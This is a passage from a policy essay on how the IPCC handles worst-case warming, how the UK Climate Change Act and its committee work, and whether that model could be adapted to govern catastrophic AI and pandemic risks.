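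The gap between coverage and probability was smaller at 550 parts per million, the level policies at the time were heading towards. Without the special report on 1.5°C, the two roughly matched there. The method is also crude, because the computer counted any temperature in the right format, including local warming in the Arctic and the preferred water temperature of salmon. Jehn and colleagues checked the mentions between 5°C and 10°C by hand and found many that had nothing to do with global warming, so coverage of extreme warming was even thinner than the count suggested. They presented the result as a starting point for discussion.

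A second study, *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (Jehn, 2022), covered every IPCC assessment since 1990 and found that the first four gave roughly equal attention to warming above and below 2°C. The fifth and sixth concentrated much more on the lower range, and only 14% of the temperatures mentioned in the sixth were above 2°C. Yet in a survey by the journal *Nature*, cited by Kemp (2023) in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, over 60% of the IPCC authors who took part expected at least 3°C of warming by the end of the century.

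Counting mentions of emissions scenarios instead of temperatures suggests nearly the opposite, that the IPCC pays too much attention to extremes. In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) found that about half of the scenario mentions in recent IPCC reports on impacts referred to the scenarios with the highest emissions, which many researchers now consider implausible.

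Both counts can be correct. A study may use a high-emissions scenario throughout but rarely write "4°C", while a chapter may repeat "2°C" because governments chose it as a target. Neither count shows whether anyone has worked out how warming could lead to mass deaths or the collapse of states. A review of the health literature comes closer to measuring this. It found that only 189 of 2,143 papers on climate and health included a dedicated discussion of extreme effects or of wider crises such as famine and conflict.

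### Why worst cases get less attention

Beard and Kemp give four reasons why researchers have neglected high warming. The Paris Agreement led them to study the temperatures governments had chosen as goals. High warming is harder to study, especially when one disaster sets off another. Scientists had learned to be cautious after years of attacks from the fossil fuel industry. Many also feared that frightening people would make them give up. The IPCC's consensus procedures add to the neglect, because they tend to limit its reports to what everyone can accept. Beard and Kemp recommend that anyone designing a similar body for other global risks take note of this problem.

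The third reason is what Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) call "erring on the side of least drama". They argue in *Climate change prediction* that scientists value restraint and therefore demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a dull one. To test this, they compared past IPCC projections with what happened. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. The projections had also left out the greenhouse gases that thawing Arctic soil could release, although that soil holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

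They acknowledge that the IPCC's first report overestimated warming, so the errors did not all go one way. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt finds the theory unconvincing in *The best case for worst case scenarios* (2019). Some scientists have made very dramatic predictions, including an imminent loss of Arctic sea ice based on little more than extending a curve. He thinks the IPCC's preference for results that researchers can quantify better explains its mistakes. When models couldn't simulate the collapse of ice sheets, for example, authors had no number to report.

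Experts will give too little space to extreme outcomes they understand poorly, whether they are trying not to sound dramatic or trying not to guess, so it hardly matters to a panel's designers which explanation is right.

Recent evidence complicates the claim that the IPCC plays things down. Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026), in *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, used language models to compare about 114,000 pairs of matching claims from IPCC reports and newspapers. They found that the summaries for policymakers lean towards the severe end of the technical summaries behind them. Roger Pielke, a long-standing critic of the IPCC and one of the three researchers who counted scenarios, calls this a "very significant finding" in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*

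But Galiani and colleagues also found that the summaries stayed within the scientifically accepted ranges, and that almost none of the shift came from picking worst-case emissions. If a technical report gives a range of 10 to 30 centimetres for some effect, a summary that stresses 30 sounds more alarming but still leaves out a small chance of two metres. The IPCC's summaries can therefore be slightly too dramatic about expected harms and still neglect catastrophes.

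### The argument over "Climate Endgame"

In *Climate Endgame*, published in August 2022, Kemp, Xu and nine colleagues argue that scientists should study catastrophic warming directly, and ask whether climate change could cause worldwide collapse or even human extinction. They define extreme climate change as warming of at least 3°C by 2100, and global catastrophic risk as the probability that, within a given period, a quarter of the world's population dies and critical systems such as food are severely disrupted.

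"Climate Endgame" proposes four lines of research: how extreme warming would unfold over the long term, how it could cause mass death, what makes societies fragile, and how these dangers combine with others such as war and disease. The last would feed into an "integrated catastrophe assessment".

Existing studies suggest that the effects of warming won't grow in proportion to temperature. In the four largest maize-producing regions, the yearly chance of losing more than 10% of production rises from 7% with 2°C of warming to 86% with 4°C. A panel that reported mainly on 2°C would miss most of that danger.

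Burgess and colleagues agreed that scientists should study catastrophes but thought discussion of climate change already gave them too much weight. They pointed to harm from earlier predictions of doom, such as the fears of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s that helped to bring about forced sterilisation and China's one-child policy. They also cited a survey in which 45% of young people said thoughts about climate change affected their daily lives. Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney-Varga (2022), in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, worried that the new research could make the problem seem unsolvable and discourage people from acting.

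The evidence on fear is mixed, and Beard and Kemp cite a study in which worry built more support for climate policy than hope did. The overpopulation example is a stronger objection, but it is mainly a warning about governments acting on bad forecasts, which careful study should make easier to spot.

In *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp and colleagues said their critics had confused high emissions with catastrophe. Disaster could come from any of five layers: emissions, the planet's response, the resulting impacts, the fragility of societies, and how people react. They calculated that if each layer independently had a 99% chance of avoiding disaster, the overall chance of disaster would still be about 5%, because 0.99⁵ is about 0.95.

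The calculation shows how small risks add up, but it assumes that one failure is enough. High emissions would kill a quarter of humanity only if the planet responded strongly and societies coped badly. If all five layers had to fail, the same 1% chances would give a total risk of one in ten billion. The truth probably lies between these figures, and the layers affect each other, so the formula can't give a reliable probability. The difference is a good argument for the research that Kemp and colleagues want, since the total risk depends on how the failures are connected.

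### What a panel on extinction risks would need

The simplest reform is a separate report or chapter on the worst cases. Kemp and colleagues asked the IPCC for a special report on catastrophic climate change, noting that none of its 14 special reports had covered the subject. Governments chose cities as the topic of the seventh cycle's special report. The outline for the next physical science report does include a chapter on abrupt changes and unlikely events with large effects, but that is a different subject from how societies might collapse.

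Worst cases also need a different method. *Looking Up at the Dam*, by the former British diplomat Simon Sharpe, contrasts scientific reviews, which cover what researchers have learned, with risk assessments, which start with the worst that could happen and then consider how likely it is. Sir David King, a former British chief scientific adviser, recalled assessing a deadly virus that had less than a 1% chance of spreading through the country. The government still acted quickly because so many people could have died.

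Sharpe spent months looking for a full risk assessment of climate change without finding one. Insurers wrote policies for one year at a time, and the Pentagon looked no more than 25 years ahead. With King's support, Sharpe and more than 60 experts from 11 countries, including military chiefs and intelligence analysts, produced one. A panel on extinction risks would need a similar mix of people, because physics and computer science can't predict how governments will behave in a crisis.

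A worst-case chapter should also have to list the disasters that can be ruled out. Schmidt gives the example of a sudden release of methane large enough to transform the climate, which is impossible because there isn't enough methane. Without a plausibility test, the chapter would fill with vivid stories, and readers would soon stop trusting it.

Scientific panels also need a formal way to publish minority views. Judges on many courts publish dissents, and the majority's ruling still stands. A panel could let any group of members above a certain size add a signed statement with its reasons and evidence. The IPCC already records governments' objections in footnotes, but scientists who disagree with their colleagues about the size of a risk need room to explain why. Each statement should list its signatories' interests, so that readers know when someone playing down a danger works for a company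 that profits from it.

On an AI panel, the dissenters might be the people who are less worried. Tucker and colleagues think the UN panel already gives catastrophic risk too much prominence, and Bengio, one of its co-chairs, is among the best-known scientists warning about it. At the launch, Bengio said science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI won't cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). That is true, but a minister can't learn from it whether the chance of such harm is one in ten or one in a million. A panel could ask each member to estimate that chance using an agreed definition and time period, publish all the answers without names, and explain why the highest and lowest differ.

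## How the UK Climate Change Act works and what it has achieved

Britain's Climate Change Act puts one minister under a legal duty to cut emissions on a fixed timetable, but leaves the choice of methods to the government. By contrast, when a scientific panel tells ministers how serious a danger is, they remain free to do nothing about it.

### From the 2050 target to the yearly reply

The Climate Change Act 2008 requires the Secretary of State (in practice, the energy secretary) to ensure that the "net UK carbon account" for 2050 is at least 100% below its 1990 level. The account is the country's greenhouse gas emissions, minus what its land and forests absorb, adjusted for carbon credits bought or sold. In 2019 ministers raised the target from 80% to 100% without a new Act, through an order that Parliament approved.

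Ministers can change the target this way only if climate science, or international law or policy, has developed significantly. They must get the Climate Change Committee's advice first and publish their reasons if they don't follow it. A government that simply found the target too expensive would have to persuade Parliament to amend the Act itself.

The Act adds five-year carbon budgets to the 2050 target because a target that far off is easy to ignore. The Secretary of State must set each budget by 30 June in the 12th year before it begins, which gives at least eleven and a half years' notice, according to the Act's explanatory notes. A five-year total leaves room for a cold winter or a broken nuclear reactor, either of which could cause the UK to miss an annual target. Ministers can also borrow up to 1% of the next budget, or carry forward any allowance they haven't used.

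The Committee must recommend a level at least six months before the deadline. It also advises on which parts of the economy could cut emissions most and how far to rely on carbon credits. Both the Committee and the minister must consider the economy, the public finances, fuel poverty and energy supplies as well as the science. The minister then puts an order to Parliament and must explain any difference from the recommended level.

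After Parliament approves the order, the minister must prepare policies that he or she considers sufficient to meet the budget. The minister must send Parliament a report setting out these policies "as soon as is reasonably practicable", with dates and an explanation of how they affect different industries.

The rest of the process repeats every year. The government publishes official emissions figures by 31 March, the Committee reports on progress by 30 June, and the government replies by 15 October. Ministers can extend the last two deadlines, and *Government response to the Climate Change Committee* (2025) is dated 29 October.

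The Climate Change Committee's reports are detailed enough to be awkward for ministers. Its *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026) found that heat pump installations in existing homes grew by 7% in 2025, compared with 56% the year before. It attributed the slowdown to a drop in installations under a scheme that had provided about a third of them in recent years. The government has since closed that scheme. The government has to respond to such criticism but doesn't have to accept it.

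### What the Committee can and cannot do

The Committee has a chair and five to eight other members. The governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland appoint them jointly, and must consider whether the group as a whole knows enough about subjects ranging from climate science to business competitiveness. Under Schedule 1 to the Act, the governments can remove a member for long absence or bankruptcy, or if they consider the member "unable or unfit" to do the job. They must also approve the chief executive. But according to the notes on that schedule, the staff are not civil servants and no MP can be a member.

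The same governments fund the Committee through grants. They can attach any conditions they choose, and the Act guarantees no minimum amount. They can direct how the Committee does its work, but not the content of its advice or reports. A hostile government could therefore cut the money that pays for the analysts, but it couldn't rewrite the Committee's reports.

The Committee can't set a budget, block a project or fine a company. It can gather information and commission research, but the Act doesn't let it make companies hand over data. This limits the Committee less than it might, because the government has to publish the most important figures.

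David Cameron, then leader of the opposition, wanted the Climate Change Committee to have executive powers and be able to adjust the targets, according to Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2025). The Labour government kept it advisory. Ministers often ignore its recommendations, including those on diets and airports. In September 2026 the Committee argued that the government could not expand Heathrow without requiring the aviation industry to clean up its emissions, but ministers still make the decision.

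The Committee has had much more success with the budgets themselves, which both Conservative and Labour governments have always set at the level it recommended. This is probably because a cap that starts in 12 years mostly constrains later governments, whereas a limit on flights would annoy voters before the next election.

### The seventh budget, step by step

The seventh carbon budget covers 2038 to 2042. Its progress through the system shows how long each stage takes:

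| Step | Who acts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend a level | Committee | February 2025 |
| Approve the level | Both Houses of Parliament | June 2026 |
| Publish a plan | Energy secretary | As soon as reasonably practicable after the vote |
| Report on progress | Committee | By 30 June each year |
| Reply to the report | Government | By 15 October each year |
| Publish the final count | Energy secretary | By 31 May 2044 |

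The Committee recommended cutting emissions to 87% below 1990 levels by 2040, as Carbon Brief's *CCC* (2025) explains. The five-year budget allows an average of 107 million tonnes a year, about a quarter of what the country emitted in 2023. Unlike the first five budgets, it includes Britain's share of international flights and shipping. The Committee estimated the net cost of reaching net zero at about £4 billion a year until 2050, which is less than 0.2% of national income and 73% below its 2020 estimate.

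The government accepted the advice, and Parliament approved a budget of 535 million tonnes days before the deadline. *'A decisive moment'* (Holder, 2026) called the majority in the Commons comfortable.

MPs voted without seeing a plan for meeting the budget. Rishi Sunak had argued as prime minister in 2023 that Parliament should consider the two together. Ed Miliband, the energy secretary, instead promised an assessment of costs and benefits before the vote and a plan afterwards, which is the order the Act sets out. Sunak had a point, because it is easier to agree on a distant target than on who will pay for measures such as heat pumps. But a detailed plan for 2038 written in 2026 would be largely guesswork, and waiting for one could leave businesses without the notice they are supposed to get.

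The official assessment of whether the UK met the budget will come 18 years after the vote. Miliband had already moved to the post of foreign secretary by September 2026. The yearly reports are meant to let Parliament see whether the country is on course while the ministers responsible are still in office.

### What happens when ministers fail

If emissions exceed a budget, the energy secretary must tell Parliament why and publish a plan to make up the excess later. The Act sets no fine or other punishment. Britain has not yet missed a budget, so nobody knows whether a court would order anything more.

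Campaigners have had more success challenging the plans. They use judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a minister reached a decision lawfully, but not whether the decision was wise. In the High Court case *Possible (The 10:10 Foundation) v Secretary of State for Transport* (2025), campaigners challenging the government's aviation strategy wanted ministers to curb demand for flights, but accepted that the merits of the strategy were for the elected government to decide.

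Friends of the Earth, ClientEarth and the Good Law Project brought the first major case, over the Net Zero Strategy, the government's 2021 plan for meeting the sixth budget (2033 to 2037). Officials had calculated that the policies whose effects they could quantify would deliver 95% of the necessary emissions cuts. They expected the other 5% to come from policies they had assessed only in general terms.

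According to the High Court's summary of *Friends of the Earth Limited v Secretary of State* (2022), the judge rejected the claimants' argument that the measurable policies had to add up to 100%, as well as an argument based on human rights. But the minister who approved the strategy had seen only the policies' combined effect. Officials had worked out what each policy would contribute but left this out of the briefing, which also didn't explain where the last 5% would come from. The judge ruled that the minister could not lawfully approve the strategy without this information, because the Act makes the minister responsible rather than officials.

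The government had also left these details out of the strategy it presented to Parliament. It argued that it only had to list its policies, but the judge held that Parliament and the public needed to see what each was expected to achieve. The court ordered a new report by the end of March 2023. The government later dropped its appeal, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *R (oao Friends of the Earth) v. Secretary of State*.

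The government published the replacement, the Carbon Budget Delivery Plan, that March, and the same three groups went back to court. This time they won because the energy secretary, Grant Shapps, had approved the plan on the assumption that every policy would work in full. ITV News' *Government acted unlawfully in approving 'reckless and inadequate' climate plan* (2024) reports that the judge called this assumption "simply not justified by the evidence". Linklaters' *UK High Court rules approval of government's Carbon Budget Delivery Plan* explains that even if Shapps had expected some policies to fall short, officials had not provided enough information to judge which ones.

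The judge gave the government a year to produce another plan, and the 2024 election pushed the deadline back to October 2025. The process had taken four years and three plans. Because of the court rulings, ministers now have to know what each policy should achieve and how likely it is to fail. This is a real gain, but the courts couldn't make the government more ambitious. The Committee found that the third plan projected slower cuts from road transport and buildings than the second, partly because earlier progress had been slow and partly because the government had lowered its ambitions.

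A case filed on 22 September 2026 tries to go further by challenging the level of a budget. The claimants, a small group called Carbon Reckoning, say nobody has done this before. They argue that the government checked the seventh budget against IPCC scenarios in which global emissions began to fall in 2020, although emissions kept rising. They also say ministers never showed that the budget was a fair share of the global effort, given Britain's wealth and past emissions.

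According to Carbon Reckoning, the government replied that the minister is entitled to decide which science to use, and that the IPCC's last full assessment was a reasonable choice. The government also argued that the Act doesn't require a calculation of fair shares. In mid-November the group was still waiting for a judge to decide whether the case could go to a full hearing.

This case looks harder to win than the earlier ones. The Act requires ministers to take scientific knowledge into account but lets them weigh it against costs and many other factors, and here they followed the Committee's advice. The dispute also shows that, because the IPCC works slowly, a government can cite its last assessment, published from 2021 to 2023, as the best available science until the next one arrives. In a separate claim, the Good Law Project and several other groups are challenging the UK's climate effort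 as a whole.

### Did the Act cut emissions?

Britain emitted 407 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2025, half as much as in 1990. It met its first three carbon budgets, which ran from 2008 to 2022, and is very likely to meet the fourth. That is a good record by international standards, but much of the fall in emissions had causes other than the Act.

Emissions were already falling when the Act passed. Power companies had begun replacing coal with gas in the 1990s, mainly because gas was cheap. European Union pollution rules later helped to close old coal plants, and the EU's carbon market made large emitters pay for permits. The recession that began in 2008 also cut demand for energy.

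The decline of industry also helped reduce emissions. The Act counts only emissions from sources in the UK, so if a British factory closes and its customers buy from abroad, the national total falls even though the world's may not. In 2025, industry accounted for 5.4 million of the 7.3 million tonnes by which emissions fell, mainly because the blast furnaces at the Port Talbot steelworks in Wales had closed. An electric furnace will replace them, with the help of a £500 million government grant, but for now much of the fall comes from the plant making less steel.

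Government policy clearly contributed to the fall in emissions from electricity generation, which accounts for almost half of the total fall since 2008. A British tax made coal power more expensive from 2013, and long-term contracts guaranteed wind farms a price for their electricity. Emissions from coal power reached zero in 2025. The Act required ministers to have such policies, but they might have adopted some of them anyway to meet EU renewable energy targets.

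Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan interviewed 33 people with close knowledge of British climate policy for *The impact of strategic climate legislation* (2021). Interviewees thought the Act had made policymaking more predictable and better informed, and had helped to transform the power sector. They were less convinced that it had produced strong enough policies in other sectors. In *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (2021), the same researchers combined interviews with an analysis of parliamentary references to the Committee, and found that politicians used it as a trusted source of evidence.

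These studies are good evidence that the Act changed how politicians and officials work. They can't show how much it cut emissions, and people who have spent years working with a law may overrate it. Fankhauser was also a member of the Committee during its first eight years.

### Easy budgets and unfinished plans

Critics also have reason to say the early budgets were too easy. Governments set the first five when the target for 2050 was still an 80% cut. The fourth budget allows emissions of 1,950 million tonnes from 2023 to 2027, excluding international flights and shipping. The UK emitted 1,124 million tonnes in the first three years, which leaves an average of 413 million for each of the last two. It emitted 367 million in 2025, so emissions in 2026 and 2027 could average about 12% above that level without breaking the law.

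Such a loose cap puts little pressure on ministers, and the Committee says the country must cut emissions much further than the fourth and fifth budgets require. The Act would let ministers tighten the fifth budget because circumstances have changed significantly, but it remains at the 1,725 million tonnes set in 2016. The sixth drops to 965 million tonnes, even though it also covers flights and shipping. Ministers could soften the drop by carrying forward unused allowances, but this would weaken the sixth budget.

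The harder test comes in 2030. Under the Paris Agreement, Britain has promised to cut emissions by then to at least 68% below 1990 levels. In June 2026 the Committee compared the government's plans with the cuts still needed to keep this promise:

| State of the plans | Share of the cuts needed by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Credible | 44% |
| Some risks | 15% |
| Significant risks | 19% |
| Insufficient | 4% |
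| Not covered by the government's plan | 17% |

The Committee thinks emissions need to fall almost twice as fast to meet the pledge. But the pledge is not a carbon budget, and the Committee found credible policies in place for the fifth budget, which covers 2028 to 2032. A government could therefore comply with the Act and still miss its pledge to other countries.

It also looks uncertain whether the government will meet the sixth carbon budget, which is legally binding. Credible plans, or plans with only some risks, cover about three-fifths of the cuts it requires. The government expects 17% of the reductions between 2031 and 2037 to come from engineered removals, which take carbon dioxide out of the air, but the Committee says the government has not explained how it will build them up so quickly.

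Even so, a legal budget lets critics add up decisions that ministers would rather discuss one at a time, which makes each decision harder to dismiss as too small to matter. In October 2026, campaigners warned in a letter that pending decisions on the Rosebank oil field, Heathrow, electric vehicle targets and money for heat pumps could together breach the legal limits, according to BusinessGreen's *'Climate climbdown'* (2026).

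### Similar laws abroad

A framework climate law sets overall goals and procedures for climate policy. By Carbon Brief's count, four countries had one when Britain passed its Act in 2008, and 69 did in October 2025. Canada and Nigeria explicitly based theirs on the British Act, in addition to the countries that the Committee lists as followers, such as New Zealand and Denmark. Many of the others are similar but not copies, and a law with the same name may lack a committee or binding budgets.

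The best-known attempt to measure what climate laws achieve is *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions from national climate legislation* (2020), by Eskander and Fankhauser. They compared laws and carbon dioxide emissions in 133 countries from 1999 to 2016, allowing for lasting differences between the countries. Each new law was associated with emissions per unit of economic output that were 0.78% lower in its first three years and 1.79% lower after that. Because countries pass many laws, these effects add up to an estimated total saving of 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over the period, about as much as the world emits in a year.

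The study covers climate laws of every kind, so it can't show whether a framework like Britain's works better than a carbon tax or a subsidy for wind farms. A law with the average effect would explain very little of the fall in British emissions, though a framework may lead to other laws that do more. Governments that pass climate laws may already be keener to cut emissions, which would make the laws look more effective than they are.

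The effect came mainly from acts passed by parliaments rather than government orders, and from countries with a strong rule of law. This fits the British experience, where ministers twice rewrote their plans because a court ordered them to. An identical law could achieve much less in a country where ministers can safely ignore judges.

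## Proposals to copy the Act for AI and extreme risks

Anyone adapting the Climate Change Act to another danger has to work out which parts depend on a measurable quantity. The Ada Lovelace Institute's work on AI regulation is a good place to start, because its researchers studied the Act closely and borrowed only some of it.

### What the Ada Lovelace Institute took from the Act

Smakman and Davies (2024) asked in *New rules?* what AI regulation could learn from how Britain governs medicines, finance and carbon emissions. For the three case studies, including Diski and Collington's, researchers held 28 interviews and three roundtables with people from regulators, companies, universities and campaign groups.

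Smakman and Davies liked that the Act sets a fixed goal and requires regular checks but lets ministers choose the policies. They also valued the independence of the Climate Change Committee, which officials and industry trust.

The Act's timing also impressed Smakman and Davies. Britain brought in strict drug testing after thalidomide, a medicine that caused severe birth defects, and rebuilt bank regulation after the crash of 2007–8. But Parliament passed the Climate Change Act to prevent a disaster, once voluntary targets had proved too weak. Smakman and Davies use this history to answer Rishi Sunak, who said as prime minister that Britain should not "rush to regulate" a technology it didn't yet understand. They argue that regulators often need legal powers to gather evidence, so a government that waits for the evidence before legislating may never get it.

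That is a good argument about AI, where companies hold much of the evidence. The Act supports it less well than they suggest, because Parliament legislated in 2008, before the worst harm but after scientists had published decades of climate research.

Smakman and Davies don't claim that carbon emissions are equivalent to AI, and they note that the Act binds only public authorities and carries no penalties. A similar legal duty might let citizens challenge AI policy in court, but Smakman and Davies would rather the public had a say earlier.

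Many of their recommendations therefore come from the other two regimes. Medicines regulation provides the model for safety checks before a product goes on sale and monitoring afterwards. Financial regulation provides the model for stress tests, in which banks must show that they could survive an imagined crisis, and for an ombudsman to handle complaints. The Act's main contribution is a way of holding the government itself to a long-term plan.

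### An AI version, clause by clause

Suppose Parliament wanted an AI law with the same main parts as the Climate Change Act. It might look like this:

| Part of the Act | AI version | Could Parliament write it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Ministers must keep the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe below a stated level | No, because nobody can measure the chance |
| Interim milestones | By set dates, outsiders test every leading model before release and developers report serious incidents | Partly: it can set the dates, but not say how much risk each step removes |
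| Adviser | An independent committee advises ministers and has a right to see models and test results | Yes |
| Yearly report | The committee tells Parliament whether ministers are keeping their promises | Yes |
| Duty to reply | Ministers answer each recommendation within three months and give reasons for any refusal | Yes |

The target is the hardest clause to transfer. A minister can measure emissions every year, but could not tell whether a policy was keeping the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe below 1%. A country would have about a 90% chance of getting through ten years safely if the yearly chance were 1%, and about a 60% chance if it were 5%, so ten quiet years would be weak evidence that the policy was working. Experts can't supply an agreed estimate either. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are and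 how likely they are.

At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 companies promised to define an intolerable level of risk and keep their models below it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) calls this sensible but hard to turn into law. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, starting with the lack of an official definition of acceptable risk. The MPs think the government should decide what risks to accept and answer to Parliament for the decision, which is how Britain chose its emissions target. But an AI target would also need a way to check whether the country had met it, and limits on compute are the main attempt to find a measurable substitute.

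Milestones are easier, because Parliament could set deadlines for safeguards. The MPs' ten gaps would be a reasonable basis for choosing those safeguards. For example, developers would have to start reporting serious incidents by one date, and a public body would need the power to halt a dangerous release by another. The deadlines would have to be closer together than the Act's five-year budgets, since a plan written in 2021 would have predated ChatGPT.

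These milestones measure effort, so ministers could meet all of them while the danger grew. Even effort is hard to enforce. Smakman and Davies cite an estimate that about 90% of bad reactions to medicines in Britain go unreported. They also cite a study of cancer drugs approved in Europe, which found that companies did not complete 47% of the required follow-up work on time. An AI milestone should therefore measure how many models outsiders have tested, not just whether a testing scheme exists.

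An AI committee would need stronger powers than the Climate Change Committee, which can rely on the government's published emissions figures. Nobody publishes equivalent figures for AI, so without a legal right to information, the committee would depend on companies to share it voluntarily.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) could do much of the technical work. The government set it up in 2023, as the AI Safety Institute, to test advanced models. According to Hansard (2026), the technology minister Baroness Lloyd told the House of Lords in June that AISI had tested more than 30 of them. But AISI examines companies' models, whereas the Climate Change Committee examines the government's policies in a yearly report. AISI is also part of the technology department, so it is badly placed to tell Parliament that the technology secretary has broken a promise.

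A duty to reply would be the easiest clause to add, because ministers already answer reports from parliamentary committees. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for new legislation in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the government had two months to respond to the committee's 20 recommendations. This deadline is a convention and applies to a single inquiry. Under a statutory duty, a minister would have to answer the same questions every year and explain why the previous year's answer had produced no results.

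A law with these last three clauses but no target would give judges less basis for assessing the government's plan. The case over the Net Zero Strategy depended partly on figures for what each policy would achieve. Without such figures for AI, a court could check that the committee had published its report and that ministers had responded to it, but it would struggle to rule that their plan was inadequate.

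### Which British proposals follow the Act?

To tell a copy of the Act from an ordinary regulator, it helps to ask whom the new body would watch. The Climate Change Committee watches ministers. A regulator watches companies, and can usually punish them. Most of the recent British proposals are for regulators:

- ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to turn AISI into an independent regulator that enforces safety standards for the most advanced models.
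- The Open Rights Group, which campaigns on privacy, wants a watchdog that could demand audits and block the use of an AI system, according to MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026).
- The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a single AI regulator that would set policy, monitor performance and enforce the rules.

A private member's bill from Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, would have created an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators, look for gaps in the law and accredit independent auditors. Looking for gaps is similar to the Climate Change Committee's work, but the authority would also have helped to run the system it was assessing.

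The closest match is a bill that Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, described in the June debate. It would have made AISI an independent statutory body that tests advanced AI and advises both the government and Parliament. Tarassenko pointed out that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, yet a future government could close it overnight. The bill failed to win a place in the ballot for parliamentary time. Tarassenko mentioned neither a target nor a duty on ministers to reply, so the bill as he described it copied only the Act's advisory body.

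The Tony Blair Institute also wanted AISI to be a statutory body with no power to regulate. It warned that, as a regulator, AISI would lose its standing as a trusted technical adviser and companies might cooperate less. ControlAI assumes in its plan that cooperation isn't enough. Both positions are reasonable. A committee doesn't need power over companies if another body has it, so Parliament could let a regulator demand access to models and let AISI test them.

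The similarity to the Climate Change Committee may be accidental. Tarassenko did not mention the Committee, and the Blair Institute suggested a different model, the National Data Guardian, an independent adviser on health data who issues guidance but can't enforce it.

An ordinary regulator may well suit AI better than a copy of the Act would, because it would have few companies to watch. But a regulator would not necessarily tell Parliament when ministers had neglected the problem. In 2024, for example, the government had set aside £400 million for AISI until the end of the decade, but only £10 million to help existing regulators deal with AI. An independent committee could have asked ministers each year to justify this split.

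Labour's change of policy on AI shows what a duty to reply might add. As Ritchie recalls in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, the party's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". By June 2026 ministers preferred to let existing regulators handle most AI at the point where people use it, and had asked 19 of them for plans. When Lord Harper asked why the policy had changed, Baroness Lloyd replied that AI has many uses and that regulators understand their own sectors. Her position is defensible, but peers got this short answer only because Harper asked with seven minutes of the debate left.

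### Laws for future generations

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies to meet today's needs without making it harder for later generations to meet theirs. A commissioner monitors these bodies, and they must follow the commissioner's recommendations or publicly explain why they haven't. This duty is much like the duty to reply in the Climate Change Act, but the Welsh law has several broad goals instead of one numerical target. Its best-known effect was to help stop a new stretch of motorway near Newport.

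In 2019 Lord Bird, the founder of the *Big Issue* magazine, introduced the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill to do something similar for the whole UK. The bill drew on *Lessons for a UK Future Generations Bill* (2019), a paper for a cross-party group of MPs and peers. The paper pointed out that the government's national risk assessment looked only two years ahead, and that no minister was responsible for long-term risks. The bill, which never became law, would have made the government publish an assessment of risks over at least the next 25 years, including unlikely but very damaging ones, along with each department's plans for dealing with them.

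The bill was less explicit about the worst risks than the research behind it. *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making* (Jones, O'Brien and Ryan, 2024) compared institutions for future generations in six countries and found that only one had explicitly considered catastrophic or existential risks. The 2019 paper called this a blind spot and recommended a clear duty to consider existential risks from new technology. But critics who shared the bill's aims noticed that it mentioned existential risk only in the explanatory notes, which carry little legal weight, and not in the main clauses.

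This omission could have mattered because a department with a general duty to consider the future can fill its report with housing and pensions, which have voter support. The critics also thought much of the bill was too vague to change anything. For example, it would have required public bodies to report their "preventative spending", but defined this so broadly that it could have covered almost everything the government pays for.

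They also had doubts about the 25-year assessment because ministers would have written it. The government's existing risk assessments had left the country badly prepared for COVID-19, even though that danger was well within their two-year horizon. Looking further ahead helps only if someone independent checks whether the plans are good.

*Lessons for a UK Future Generations Bill* proposed a commissioner or commission to do some of this checking, but with limited powers, because stronger bodies elsewhere had not lasted. Israel's commission, which had a veto over legislation, closed after five years. The Climate Change Committee fits that advice well, but the paper instead cites the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner as precedents.

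### An independent judge of Britain's preparations

Two later inquiries focused on emergencies. *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, published by a House of Lords committee in December 2021, recommended an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a government chief risk officer. That post was modelled more closely on the chief risk officers of banks and other large companies than on the Climate Change Committee. The office would have judged the government from outside, as the Climate Change Committee does, but with no legal target to judge it against.

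The government chose to appoint a head of resilience within the Cabinet Office and to make a yearly statement to Parliament. The statement resembles the Act's yearly report but has no independent author.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry went further in its first report, in July 2024, calling for an independent statutory body to advise all four UK governments on civil emergencies, assess how well they had prepared and recommend what they still needed. It recommended setting up a temporary version within a year, before Parliament had passed a law. Each government would report to its own legislature at least every three years and say which recommendations it had accepted or rejected.

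Together these proposals include an adviser, a regular report and a duty to reply, so they are closer to the structure of the Climate Change Act than most of the plans for AI are. The recommendation for the new body does not mention the Climate Change Committee, though, and the resemblance probably arises because both respond to governments' tendency to judge their own preparations leniently. In January 2025 the government agreed that it needed outside advice and challenge, but it did not commit to a new statutory body.

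A pandemic law could include a target. In 2021 the G7 backed a goal of having vaccines, treatments and tests ready within 100 days of the start of a pandemic threat. Officials can rehearse and time parts of that process. They could also count hospital beds or protective masks. These figures would show whether ministers have kept their commitments, though not how likely a pandemic is.

### What can one country do about foreign AI?

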